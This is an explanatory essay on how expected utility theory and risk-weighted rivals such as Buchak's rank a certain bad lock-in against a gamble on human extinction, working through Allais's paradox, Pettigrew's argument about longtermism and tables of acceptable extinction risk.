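# Permanent Bad Lock-In or a Gamble on Extinction: How Non-Expected-Utility Theories Rank Them

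## What is the choice, and how does expected utility rank it?

In writing on humanity's long-run future, a lock-in is a state in which the world's main institutions, values or distribution of power have become effectively permanent. The standard worry is a bad lock-in, such as a global authoritarian regime that never falls. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, explains how advanced AI could make one possible. An AI system tasked with enforcing a constitution could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and reload old versions to check that its goals had not drifted.

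Avoiding a lock-in may mean accepting a higher risk of human extinction. In the paper's example, small terrorist groups have acquired bioweapons that could kill everyone on Earth, and the world's governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. If they do, the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century drops from 1% to zero. But the world government would entrench authoritarian control and reduce moral and cultural diversity, making civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time.

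Decision theory is the study of how to choose under uncertainty. Its standard method, expected utility theory (EU), values an option by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Under EU, refusing the world government is worth 99% of a full future and forming it is worth 95%, so the governments should refuse. Other theories of choice can reverse verdicts like this one, and it is easier to see how in a simpler choice.

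### The options and the scale

One option guarantees a permanent bad lock-in. The other is a gamble in which humanity goes extinct with probability q and otherwise reaches flourishing, a very good long-run future. Extinction has value 0, flourishing has value 1, and the lock-in has value ℓ, which is negative if the lock-in is worse than extinction.

The 0 and the 1 are conventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares utility with temperature, which Celsius and Fahrenheit measure equally well from different zeros and in different units. The substantive question is where the lock-in falls relative to the two fixed points, which decision theorists usually answer with gambles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), someone choosing a holiday prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam.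 We can find her utility for Bangkok by raising the chance of Cardiff in a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam until she is indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok. If that happens at three quarters, Bangkok has utility 0.75 on a scale from Amsterdam at 0 to Cardiff at 1.

If this procedure defines ℓ only by the gamble at which somebody is indifferent, EU's ranking follows by definition and cannot be disputed. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that the standard interpretation of utility offers no measure of how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another independently of her preferences over gambles. Asking whether EU ranks the lock-in correctly therefore requires a value based on a separate judgement of how good the lock-in would be compared with extinction and flourishing. Many critics of EU hold that such judgements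 make sense, and ℓ is a value of that kind.

The lock-in is certain, so its expected utility is ℓ. The expected utility of the gamble is q × 0 + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − q. A chooser who follows EU takes the gamble when 1 − q exceeds ℓ, that is, when q is below 1 − ℓ.

| Value of the lock-in (ℓ) | Loss compared with flourishing | Highest acceptable extinction risk (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
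| 0.1 | 90% | 90% |
| −1 | 200% | any, even certain extinction |

The acceptable risk of extinction equals the share of flourishing's value that the lock-in would forfeit, up to a maximum of 100%. The world government belongs in the top row, where the limit is 5%. The actual risk is 1%, so expected utility clearly favors the gamble. The bottom row matches a scenario in the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022). For a billion years, about ten billion people are alive at any time, and most of them live in unremitting pain, perhaps as slaves of a small oligarchy. Pettigrew sets the total at exactly as bad as the best future is good, so the lock-in is worth −1 and even certain extinction, at 0, is better.

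Many readers will find the third row hard to accept. A lock-in worth 0.1 is still better than extinction, but someone who follows EU would take an 89% risk of killing everyone to escape it.

### Why both outcomes count as existential catastrophes

Much of the literature classes both extinction and severe lock-in as existential risks. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens either to end Earth-originating intelligent life early or to bring about the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Under his classification, an authoritarian lock-in with advanced technology would be a flawed realisation, while one that froze technology at a low level would be permanent stagnation.

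Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses definitions on which an existential catastrophe destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. She suggests 90% for the fraction, though she also finds 50% reasonable. As above, immediate, painless extinction has zero value. If humanity would otherwise have flourished, a lock-in is an existential catastrophe when ℓ is below 0.1 on the 90% threshold, or below 0.5 on the 50% threshold. A lock-in worth 0.95 therefore doesn't qualify on either threshold. A lock-in worth −1 qualifies on both, and loses twice as much value as extinction does.

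Two existential catastrophes can therefore differ more in value than extinction and flourishing do. This matters for maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that one should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. If a lock-in counts as an existential catastrophe when it is worth less than 0.5, someone who applied maxipok mechanically would accept a lock-in worth 0.51 rather than run any risk of extinction, but would run a 99% risk of extinction to escape one worth 0.49. Bostrom does not claim that the rule always holds. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses the world government case against it, since maxipok favours forming the government. The paper also observes that a permanent dictatorship could be anything from maximally bad to maximally good, depending on what the dictator wanted. We can therefore infer little about ℓ from the fact that a lock-in is coming.

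### Two things called risk aversion

Someone might refuse the 89% gamble for either of two reasons, both of which people ordinarily call "risk aversion." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rivals to expected utility illustrates them with two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between none and two. One loves coffee but cannot tolerate more than one cup. The other would enjoy a second cup as much as the first, but would risk a guaranteed cup only for a very large potential gain.

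EU can accommodate the first drinker because her utility function is curved, so extra coffee adds less and less utility. Utility can curve in the same way for humanity's future. Suppose a lock-in contains a quarter of the total welfare of flourishing, and utility rises with the square root of welfare. The lock-in then has a utility of 0.5, and the highest acceptable extinction risk falls from 75% to 50%. Mogensen argues that EU may even require a curve. Once gambles can have infinitely many outcomes, natural extensions of the theory's axioms imply that utility is bounded. Total welfare seems to have no limit, so utility cannot keep rising in proportion to it. He illustrates this with an S-shaped curve, which makes a chooser cautious about welfare when the world as a whole is better than an empty one and risk-seeking when it is worse.

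The second drinker is a problem for EU. Two cups are worth exactly twice as much to her as one, so under EU she ought to be indifferent between the sure cup and the coin flip. Pettigrew describes a similar case, in which a birdwatcher takes the same pleasure in every new species. She can go to a reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or to another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second reserve has the higher expected utility, by 50 to 49, but choosing the first does not seem irrational.

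A theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin makes it hard to defend EU by insisting that such people have curved utility functions, whatever they report about themselves. If an EU maximiser would turn down a coin flip between losing $100 and winning $110 whatever her wealth, she must also turn down a coin flip between losing $1,000 and winning any sum, however large. So if curvature alone explains people's mild caution about small bets, it also implies that they would be absurdly cautious about large ones.

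It can still be hard to tell which attitude lies behind someone's reluctance to gamble. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and wonderfully happy people. It reports the common-sense intuition that no better future would justify giving up this utopia for a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of that better future. The paper treats this intuition as evidence that the utopia already has a good part of the value that any future could have. But a person who believed that the better future was ten thousand times as good could also be reluctant to gamble, if she gave the likely extinction more weight than its probability.

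Risk aversion in the strict sense means giving worse outcomes extra weight. The best-known theory that permits it is the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, in which an outcome's weight depends on both its probability and its rank among the possible outcomes.

### Independence and the Allais paradox

EU rules out the extra weight through its independence axiom. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a person whose preferences over lotteries meet four conditions ranks those lotteries by expected utility, for some utility function. She can compare any two lotteries (completeness). If she likes A at least as much as B and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C (transitivity). She would accept a small enough chance of any outcome, however bad, in return for a likely gain (continuity). The fourth condition, independence, is the contested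 one. If she prefers X to Y, she also prefers a lottery between X and Z to a lottery between Y and Z, provided Z is equally likely in both.

Suppose someone prefers the certain lock-in to the gamble, and then learns that an asteroid has a 50% chance of wiping out humanity whatever anyone chooses. Under independence, she must still prefer the lock-in, because the asteroid is equally likely to hit under either option.

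The French economist Maurice Allais challenged this axiom in 1953 with two pairs of lotteries. In the version below, a draw picks one of a hundred tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Option B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Option C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Option D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Offered A or B, most people take A. Offered C or D, most take D. They don't want to risk a sure million, but when nothing is guaranteed, they accept one extra chance in a hundred of winning nothing for a shot at five million. Yet within each pair the last column is the same for both options, and without that column the two pairs are identical. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* concludes that, under independence, the payoff on those 89 tickets should not affect the choice because it is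 the same either way, so a consistent person takes the safer option both times or the riskier one both times.

No utility function fits the common answers. Give $0 the utility 0 and $5 million the utility 1, and let m be the utility of $1 million. Preferring A to B requires m > 0.89m + 0.10, which simplifies to 0.11m > 0.10. Preferring D to C requires 0.10 > 0.11m. These two requirements contradict each other for every value of m, so changing the curvature of the utility function can't reconcile them.

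We can replace $0 with extinction, $1 million with the lock-in and $5 million with flourishing. A chooser with Allais's pattern would keep a guaranteed lock-in rather than accept a 1% risk of extinction for a 10% chance of flourishing. If extinction were already at least 89% likely, the same person would give up an 11% chance of the lock-in for a 10% chance of flourishing. No value of ℓ makes both choices consistent with EU.

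Some defenders of EU reply that the common answers are a mistake. If the ticket drawn is one of the last 89, the choice makes no difference, and if it is one of the first eleven, the two decisions offer the same options. The risk-averse chooser can answer that she is evaluating each option as a whole, and that the last 89 tickets matter to her because they determine whether option A guarantees anything. The two sides then disagree about whether a guarantee can be a reason in its own right, and the example alone cannot settle that.

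John Broome and others reply instead that the table describes the outcomes wrongly. Winning nothing after turning down a certain million brings regret, so it is worse than winning nothing after a long shot, and once the description includes the regret, the conflict with EU disappears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy survey of decision theory points out that redescribing outcomes in this way could make any preferences fit EU, which would then rule nothing out. The reply also works less well for extinction, which leaves nobody to feel regret. A defender could say that a history in which humanity threw away a safe option is worse in itself, but that is a new claim about value and needs its own argument.

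The objection with the largest literature is that people who violate independence may later no longer want to carry out the plan they judged best at the start. Gustafsson defends the axiom along these lines in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, while acknowledging that the apparent rationality of Allais's pattern is the main objection to the axiom. The objection about plans looks stronger than the other two because it does not rest on finding independence obvious.

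### What the bare choice leaves out

A gamble on a better future can also end in lock-in. In Pettigrew's model, the probability of extinction within a century is one in a hundred, that of the long happy future is one in a hundred thousand, and that of the long miserable future is one in ten million. Lowering the probability of extinction raises the probabilities of all the other futures in proportion, including the miserable one. This complicates the EU comparison only slightly. If the gamble has a probability s of ending in the same lock-in that the other option makes certain, independence lets the chooser cancel that part from both sides. She then compares ℓ with (1 − q − s)/(1 − s), the probability of flourishing given that the gamble does not end in lock-in. Without independence, she cannot rely on this cancellation, and the chance of lock-in within the gamble can change the ranking.

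Nobody knows q, either. Bostrom called estimates of 10–20% for total existential risk this century fairly typical among people who had studied the question, and added that they rely heavily on subjective judgement. If these are read as extinction risks and the lock-in is worth 0.85, the threshold is 15%, so EU favours the gamble at 10% and the lock-in at 20%. EU requires a single probability to rank the options. Some rival theories use a set of probabilities, and they differ in how much caution they recommend in response to the spread.

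Governments and AI developers also usually face such a choice more than once. They can wait, gather evidence and choose again until lock-in or extinction ends the sequence. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an EU maximiser always seeks free evidence that may bear on her decision. Someone who violates independence sometimes does better, by her own standards, by refusing such evidence.

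## How much extinction risk would a risk-averse chooser run to avoid a lock-in?

Suppose the lock-in is bad but still better than extinction, so ℓ lies between 0 and 1. Someone who follows EU will run an extinction risk of up to 1 − ℓ to escape it. Under risk-weighted expected utility (REU), a chooser who gives bad outcomes extra weight has a smaller maximum risk, which we can calculate from how much extra weight she gives them.

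### How the weighting works

Buchak's *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (2023) uses the example of a trip to the beach. The trip is worth 2 if the weather is cold, 3 if it is warm and 6 if it is hot, with probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40%. Multiplying each value by its probability and adding the results gives an expected utility of 4. We can reach the same total by starting from the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by its probability. The trip is worth at least 2 whatever happens, there is an 80% chance of gaining at least 1 more, and there is a 40% chance of gaining a further 3, so the expected utility is 2 + (0.8 × 1) + (0.4 × 3) = 4.

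REU keeps this procedure but replaces each probability with a weight. A risk function r takes the probability p of doing at least this well and returns the weight r(p). If r(p) = p², the 0.8 becomes 0.64 and the 0.4 becomes 0.16, so the trip is worth only 2 + 0.64 + 0.48 = 3.12. For outcomes with values u₁ to uₙ, ordered from worst to best, and probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the formula is:

REU = u₁ + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃ + … + pₙ)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

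The risk function must satisfy r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and it must never fall as p rises. When r(p) = p, the formula reduces to expected utility. The examples below use r(p) = p^k. When k is above 1, the function is convex, meaning it gets steeper as p rises, and the chooser is risk-averse.

Warm and hot weather are equally likely in the example, but at k = 2, warm weather has a weight of 0.64 − 0.16 = 0.48 and hot weather has a weight of only 0.16. Cold weather, with a probability of 0.2, has a weight of 0.36.

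Applying the risk function to each outcome's own probability, without regard to its rank, can place one option above another that is better in every possible case. Quiggin (2022) recalls in *Production under uncertainty and choice under uncertainty* that an economist named Handa proposed a model along these lines in 1977, and that the journal received many comments pointing out this error. Suppose a coin flip replaces a certain lock-in worth 0.50 with one worth either 0.51 or 0.52. The new option is better however the coin lands, but if we square each probability separately, its value is only 0.25 × 0.51 + 0.25 × 0.52, or about 0.26. Under REU with k = 2, it is worth 0.51 + 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.5125, which is more than the 0.50 of the certain lock-in.

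Quiggin fixed the problem in *A theory of anticipated utility* (1982) by letting an outcome's weight depend on its rank as well as its probability. His original version required a probability of one half to keep a weight of one half, which would exclude r(p) = p², but later versions dropped the restriction. He also took the probabilities as given. Lara Buchak extended the model to a person's own degrees of belief. The model needs this extension to cover human extinction, because nobody can estimate the probability of extinction from a record of past cases. She also argued that people who choose this way are rational, whereas much of the earlier work aimed to describe how people choose.

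### Why such weighting might be rational

Buchak's *Risk and Tradeoffs* starts from the idea that decision theory is about taking good means to one's ends. EU accounts for how much a person values each end and how likely each action is to achieve it, but Buchak argues that this leaves something out. Two governments could agree that a lock-in is worth half as much as flourishing and that the alternative carries a 40% risk of extinction. Those values and probabilities would not settle whether to secure something of moderate value or try for something much better at the risk of ending up with nothing.

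EU requires everyone to rank gambles by their average utility. Buchak sees no more reason to require a single attitude to risk than a single set of desires. On her view, the risk function describes how a person "structures the realization" of their aims, and rational people can do this differently, including by following EU. The limit REU sets on acceptable extinction risk therefore depends on the person's attitude to risk.

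The extra weight does not change a risk-averse chooser's probabilities, so she and an EU follower can give the same estimate of q and still disagree about whether to gamble. A pessimist, by contrast, thinks that extinction is more likely because it would be bad. Buchak's axioms rule this out by requiring that if a person would rather have a good outcome depend on one event than on another, she has the same preference whatever the rest of the gamble contains. Her probabilities then stay fixed when the stakes change.

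The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares choice under risk to distributive justice. Someone making a risky choice can think of her possible future selves as a group of people and ask how much weight the luckier ones should get. The analogy makes concern for the worst-off self look familiar and decent. But it is weak in one respect, because only one of the possible selves will ever exist, whereas the worst-off person in a society is real and suffers for other people's good fortune. A defender of expected utility theory can accept that we should give priority to the worst-off people and deny that anything similar follows for possible selves.

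### The highest acceptable extinction risk

The lock-in is certain, so there is no improvement to weight and its REU is simply ℓ. The gamble has extinction, at 0, as its worst outcome and offers one improvement, to flourishing at 1, with probability 1 − q. Its REU is therefore r(1 − q), or (1 − q)^k. The chooser takes the gamble when (1 − q)^k is greater than ℓ. Taking the k-th root of both sides and rearranging gives the condition

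q < 1 − ℓ^(1/k)

| Value of the lock-in (ℓ) | k = 1 (EU) | k = 1.5 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5% | 3.4% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 37% | 29% | 21% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 78% | 68% | 54% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 95% | 90% | 78% |

Each figure is the highest extinction risk the chooser would accept to escape the lock-in, and the figures fall from left to right in every row. Risk aversion favours the lock-in because it is guaranteed, while the gamble could turn out worse. The weighting doesn't change the guaranteed value, but it shrinks the contribution of the gamble's one good outcome. Any convex risk function does this, because it gives every probability between 0 and 1 a weight lower than the probability itself.

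Risk aversion lowers the limit proportionally most when the lock-in is mild. For values of ℓ close to 1, the limit is roughly the EU limit divided by k, so a chooser with k = 2 accepts about half as much risk as EU allows, and one with k = 3 about a third. The 1.7% in the top row is still above the 1% risk in the world-government case.

When the lock-in is severe, risk aversion makes much less difference. As ℓ approaches 0, the highest extinction risk a chooser would accept approaches 100% for every k, because the lock-in is then barely better than extinction. Only a chooser who considers nothing but the worst outcome would accept every lock-in that was even slightly better than extinction. So REU partly explains why people are reluctant to accept an 89% risk of extinction to escape a lock-in worth 0.1, but at k = 2 they should still accept a risk of 68%.

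### How much risk aversion is reasonable?

Whether those figures are a problem for REU depends on what counts as a high value of k. Pettigrew illustrates the scale with a birdwatcher who enjoys each new species as much as the last. For her, a reserve with an even chance of 100 new species or none is worth 100 × 0.5^k certain sightings, so she prefers a reserve with 49 certain sightings if k is above about 1.03.

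At k = 1.5, the even chance is worth 35.4 certain sightings, and with very slightly more risk aversion she would take 35 for certain instead. Pettigrew calls this degree of risk aversion moderate. She would also prefer 72 certain sightings to an 80% chance of 100, and 4 certain sightings to a 10% chance of 100. The even chance is worth 25 sightings at k = 2 and 12.5 at k = 3.

According to Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Buchak thinks it is not unreasonable to care five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half, but that this is close to the limit of reasonable caution. The better half then has a weight of one sixth, which corresponds to a k of about 2.6. At that k, the birdwatcher would trade her even chance of 100 species for 17 certain ones. The k = 3 column in the table assumes more caution than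 this.

At Buchak's limit, the highest acceptable extinction risk is about 24% for a lock-in worth 0.5 and about 59% for a lock-in worth 0.1. These figures assume a power function, but any convex risk function that gives a 50% chance of the better outcome a weight of one sixth would put the second figure between 54% and 70%. So someone as cautious as Buchak thinks reasonable would still accept a more than 50% chance of human extinction to avoid a lock-in worth a tenth as much as flourishing.

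Many people would refuse a gamble like that even if the risk of extinction were far lower. But to refuse any extinction risk above 10% when ℓ is 0.1, a chooser needs a k of about 22, and a birdwatcher that cautious would prefer one certain sighting to a 50% chance of three million. Hardly anyone is that risk-averse about anything else, so two other explanations are each more plausible than extreme risk aversion. People who refuse probably think that a lock-in worth living through has much more than a tenth of the value of flourishing, or they object to gambling with everyone's lives for reasons unrelated to the value of the outcomes.

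### How a coin flip can reverse the ranking

In a straight choice between the lock-in and the gamble, an REU maximiser behaves exactly like an EU maximiser who values the lock-in at ℓ^(1/k). For example, an REU maximiser with k = 2 facing a lock-in worth 0.25 accepts an extinction risk of up to 50%, as does an EU maximiser whose utility is the square root of welfare. The two can choose differently when this choice is only one part of a larger gamble.

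Suppose the lock-in is worth 0.5, the extinction risk is 40% and k is 2. In a direct choice, the chooser prefers the lock-in, which scores 0.50 against the gamble's 0.36. Now suppose the chooser picks an option before a fair coin is flipped. If it lands heads, humanity flourishes regardless of the choice. If it lands tails, humanity gets the chosen option.

Picking the lock-in now guarantees at least 0.5 and gives a one-half chance of another 0.5, so the plan is worth 0.5 + 0.5² × 0.5 = 0.625. Picking the gamble leads to flourishing with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 and to extinction otherwise, so that plan is worth 0.8² = 0.640.

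| | Lock-in | Gamble | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| REU (k = 2), straight choice | 0.500 | 0.360 | Lock-in |
| REU (k = 2), choice only on tails | 0.625 | 0.640 | Gamble |
| EU, straight choice | 0.500 | 0.600 | Gamble |
| EU, choice only on tails | 0.750 | 0.800 | Gamble |

The independence axiom forbids this reversal, since heads has the same probability and the same result under both options. The reversal occurs because the coin changes the weights on what the chooser gains and loses by switching from the lock-in to the gamble. She loses 0.5 if she gets extinction instead of the lock-in and gains 0.5 if she gets flourishing. Without the coin, the losses fall in the worst 40% of cases, which have a combined weight of 0.64, and the gains have a weight of only 0.36. With the coin, the losses fall in the worst 20% of cases, with a weight of 0.36. The gains fall in the next 30%, because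 the flourishing from heads fills the top half of the ranking under both options. Their weight is 0.64 − 0.25 = 0.39, slightly more than that of the losses.

The coin raises the highest extinction risk she would accept on tails from 29% to 42%. If flourishing were already 90% likely whatever she chose, the limit would be 49%, almost the same as under EU. A background chance of extinction does not raise the limit when the risk function is a power function. If heads meant an asteroid that killed everyone, she would still prefer the lock-in, by 0.125 to 0.09, because the coin would multiply the value of both options by a quarter. She has Allais's pattern of preferences when extinction, the lock-in and flourishing replace his three prizes, for any ℓ between about 0.33 and 0.83.

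### What defenders and critics make of the reversal

Critics object to this reversal as they do to Allais's pattern. They argue that the coin does not change the two options she faces if it lands tails. The flourishing that heads would have brought does not help anyone living under the lock-in or facing extinction.

Buchak answers that the chooser compares whole plans. With the coin, the future remains uncertain whichever option she picks, and the gamble is only half as likely to end in extinction as it was before. In Buchak's example with money, someone is just willing to accept $20 less if a coin lands tails in return for $10 more if it lands heads, provided that heads is the worse side for her. She refuses the same trade when tails is the worse side. She need not have changed her mind about what $10 is worth or how likely heads is. The trade raises her minimum when heads is the worse side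 and her maximum when tails is, and she cares more about raising the minimum.

This answer shows that the reversal follows from a stable attitude and need not be a careless error. It will not persuade someone who thinks the attitude itself is mistaken.

Pettigrew proposes building risk attitudes into the values of outcomes, by letting an outcome's value depend on the option that contains it. This might make both choices fit EU. His method divides each outcome's weighted contribution by its probability. Applied to the plan of taking the lock-in on tails, it gives the lock-in 0.75 and flourishing 0.5. These values average to 0.625, as they should, but they rank the lock-in above flourishing. If we move the zero of the original scale up to the value of the lock-in, the lock-in scores 0 and flourishing scores 0.25, so the order reverses. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak concludes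 that the new numbers don't measure anything recognisable in the chooser's preferences, since the choice of zero is only a convention. This seems right. The method produces sums that match EU's, but its values no longer measure how good the outcomes are.

Pettigrew also has a more direct argument against REU, based on accuracy. Consider two bets on a coin toss, one that pays 100 on heads and nothing on tails, and another that pays 100 on tails and nothing on heads. An EU follower values each bet at 50, while a risk-averse person with k = 2 values each at 25. However the coin lands, one bet pays 100 and the other pays nothing, so the squared errors add up to 5,000 for the EU follower and 6,250 for the risk-averse person. Pettigrew proves more generally that for any set of REU valuations that departs from EU, some set of EU valuations is closer to the truth in every case.

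The argument shows that a risk-averse person's valuations do worse as estimates, but Buchak points out that it does not show her choosing an option that is worse in every case. The result also relies on a measure that penalises large errors disproportionately. If we simply add up the distances, the errors in this example come to 100 for both people. Someone who accepts Buchak's account of the risk function also has no reason to treat REU as an estimate of how things will turn out, since it measures how well an option serves the chooser's aims given the whole range of results. The accuracy argument is therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who does not already think that an option's value is a forecast.

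The philosopher Rachael Briggs makes a criticism that is harder to dismiss. Under REU, as the coin flip shows, how much one part of a gamble contributes to its value depends on the other parts. A risk-averse chooser working out the best option on tails therefore also has to consider heads, which an EU follower can ignore. Buchak says that such a chooser can still simplify her decisions in natural ways, but concedes that ordinary decisions are harder under REU.

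This drawback could be considerable for decisions about humanity's future. To judge whether escaping a lock-in worth 0.5 justifies a 40% risk of extinction, a government would need to know how likely humanity is to flourish whatever the government does. The limits in the first table hold only when the lock-in is certain and the gamble is the only route to flourishing. The more likely humanity is to flourish anyway, the closer a risk-averse government should come to the EU answer.

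## What changes when the lock-in is worse than extinction?

Risk aversion has favoured the lock-in so far because extinction was the worst possible outcome. If life under the lock-in is bad enough to make ℓ negative, the lock-in becomes the worst outcome and extinction becomes the middle one. A risk-averse chooser then puts the extra weight on the lock-in.

If the lock-in is worse than extinction, the original choice is easy. Even certain extinction beats the lock-in, so REU and EU both favour the gamble at every q and k. The choice is harder when the lock-in is only a possibility. If humanity survives, it may flourish or end up in a terrible lock-in, and raising the chance of survival may raise the chance of both. Someone who cares most about avoiding the worst outcome might therefore prefer a higher risk of extinction to a lower one.

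### Extinction as the middle outcome

Suppose flourishing is worth 1, extinction 0 and the lock-in −1, and that survival leads to the lock-in with probability s and otherwise to flourishing. The REU of surviving is −1 + 2(1 − s)^k, which is higher than that of certain extinction when (1 − s)^k is above one half. An EU follower would accept up to a 50% risk of lock-in rather than go extinct. The maximum falls to 29% at k = 2, and to about 24% at a k of about 2.6, Buchak's limit of reasonable caution.

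These limits match those on the risk of extinction when the lock-in was worth 0.5, because in both cases the certain outcome lies halfway between the other two, and only these relative positions matter. For other negative values of ℓ, the limit is 1 − (−ℓ/(1 − ℓ))^(1/k). If the lock-in is ten times as bad as flourishing is good, an EU follower accepts a lock-in risk of up to about 9%, and someone with k = 2 accepts less than 5%.

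Most options carry some risk of both bad outcomes. Here are two of them, again with the lock-in at −1:

| | Lock-in | Extinction | Flourishing | EU | REU (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Option B | 10% | 42% | 48% | 0.38 | 0.04 |

Option A has an REU of −1 + 0.8² + 0.6² = 0.00, and option B has an REU of −1 + 0.9² + 0.48² = 0.04. The risk-averse chooser therefore ranks option B first, even though it more than doubles the risk of extinction.

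Moving from A to B shifts ten percentage points of probability from lock-in to extinction, which is a gain, and twelve from flourishing to extinction, which is a loss. Under EU the loss is larger, by 0.12 to 0.10. Under REU the gain is larger, because the ten points come from the worst outcome, where they have a weight of 0.81 − 0.64 = 0.17, and the twelve come from the best, where they have a weight of 0.36 − 0.23 = 0.13. The ranking of A and B reverses when k is about 1.4.

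The ranking also depends on how bad the lock-in is. EU favours B if ℓ is below −1.2, while a chooser with k = 2 favours B if ℓ is below −0.76, so the two disagree only between those values. If ℓ is positive, B is worse under both theories because it only moves probability to the worst outcome.

### Pettigrew's argument

Pettigrew uses this reversal against longtermism, the view that our most urgent priorities are to ensure a long future for humanity and to improve the lives in it. Its proponents usually argue that such work does more expected good than any other use of the same money. In the paper, published in *The Monist* in 2024, Pettigrew accepts their account of what is good and changes only the theory of choice.

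His model has four possible futures:

| Future | Utility | Value if flourishing is 1 | Probability if nobody intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Mediocre | 10¹¹ | 1 in 100 million | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | almost 0 | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | −1 | 1 in 10 million |

One unit of utility is a year of human life at an extraordinary level of pleasure, so ten billion people living at that level for a billion years gives 10¹⁹ units. "Mediocre" covers good-but-not-great futures, including long ones in which some people are happy and many are miserable, and shorter ones with a higher average. Pettigrew values a mediocre future at ten years of the happy future, and gives extinction a small positive value for the century that people live through beforehand.

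The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. This is a concession to longtermists, who point to the great rise in average well-being over the past thousand years and expect it to continue.

A donor can do nothing or give to one of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction, and the Quiet End Foundation raises it by the same amount. The probabilities of the other three futures rise or fall in proportion. Pettigrew once describes the change in the extinction probability as one in ten thousand, but his table and results use one in a hundred thousand.

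Under EU, the Happy Future Fund ranks first, doing nothing second and the Quiet End Foundation last. A donation to the Happy Future Fund adds about a billion units of expected utility. If the same money could save a hundred young children from a fatal illness, it would add about seven thousand years of life, at a lower level of happiness. Under REU, with k at 1.5 or more, the order reverses, so the Quiet End Foundation, which raises the probability of extinction, ranks first and the Happy Future Fund, which lowers it, ranks last.

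To get from this ranking to a moral conclusion, Pettigrew needs to assume that REU is the correct decision theory, and that the right choice is the one it recommends when morality sets the utilities and the chooser supplies her own probabilities and attitude to risk, provided these are reasonable. On these assumptions, anyone who is moderately risk-averse ought to support the Quiet End Foundation. A stronger version of the argument extends this conclusion to everybody, on the principle that we should choose by the risk attitudes of the people our choice affects.

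Consequentialism, which many longtermists accept, doesn't by itself give them a reason to reject the premise about REU. It tells them which outcomes are best, but not how to choose when they are unsure what their actions will cause. If a birdwatcher may reasonably prefer the safer reserve, a longtermist needs a further reason to deny that a donor may treat happy lives the same way.

Pettigrew doesn't offer this as advice. He writes that he doesn't know what overall conclusion to draw, and that he hopes readers will neither redirect their giving nor abandon the framework behind the argument. Mogensen thinks Pettigrew's target is the practice of setting priorities by combining a theory of value with a theory of choice and accepting whatever follows. Readers who find the conclusion absurd face the challenge of saying which part of the model is wrong.

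### What drives the result

The mediocre future and extinction are both worth almost nothing on this scale, so we can set them aside for now. Let p be the probability of the happy future and s the probability of the miserable one. The REU of humanity's prospects is then roughly −1 + (1 − s)^k + p^k.

Lowering the risk of extinction raises p and s by the same small percentage. For each 1% rise, p^k grows by about k × p^k per cent of flourishing's value, and (1 − s)^k shrinks by about k × s(1 − s)^(k−1) per cent. Work on survival therefore helps only if

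p^k > s(1 − s)^(k−1)

At k = 1 the condition is p > s, so the happy future must be the more likely of the two. When s is very small and k is modest, the right-hand side is almost equal to s. If the lock-in is worth ℓ rather than −1, we multiply the right-hand side by −ℓ.

If the probability of the happy future (p) is 1 in 100,000 and that of the miserable one (s) is 1 in 10 million, the two sides are equal at k = 1.4. If p is 0.5 and s is 0.005, the happy future is still a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, but the ranking doesn't flip until k reaches about 7.7, which is about three times Buchak's limit.

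The ratio of good to bad futures therefore cannot settle the question for a risk-averse chooser. At k = 1.5, the miserable future has a probability of 1 in ten million and a weight of 1.5 in ten million. The happy future has a probability of 100 in ten million but a weight of only 0.3 in ten million. Most of the reversal comes from the happy future's reduced weight. Pettigrew's donor therefore differs from an EU follower mainly in almost ignoring a small chance of something wonderful, and less in her extra concern about misery.

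The table below gives the probability of the happy future above which lowering the risk of extinction ranks higher than leaving it alone.

| Risk aversion (k) | Happy future 100 times as likely as miserable | Happy future 10 times as likely as miserable |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% |
| 2.6 (Buchak's limit) | 6% | 23% |
| 3 | 10% | 31% |

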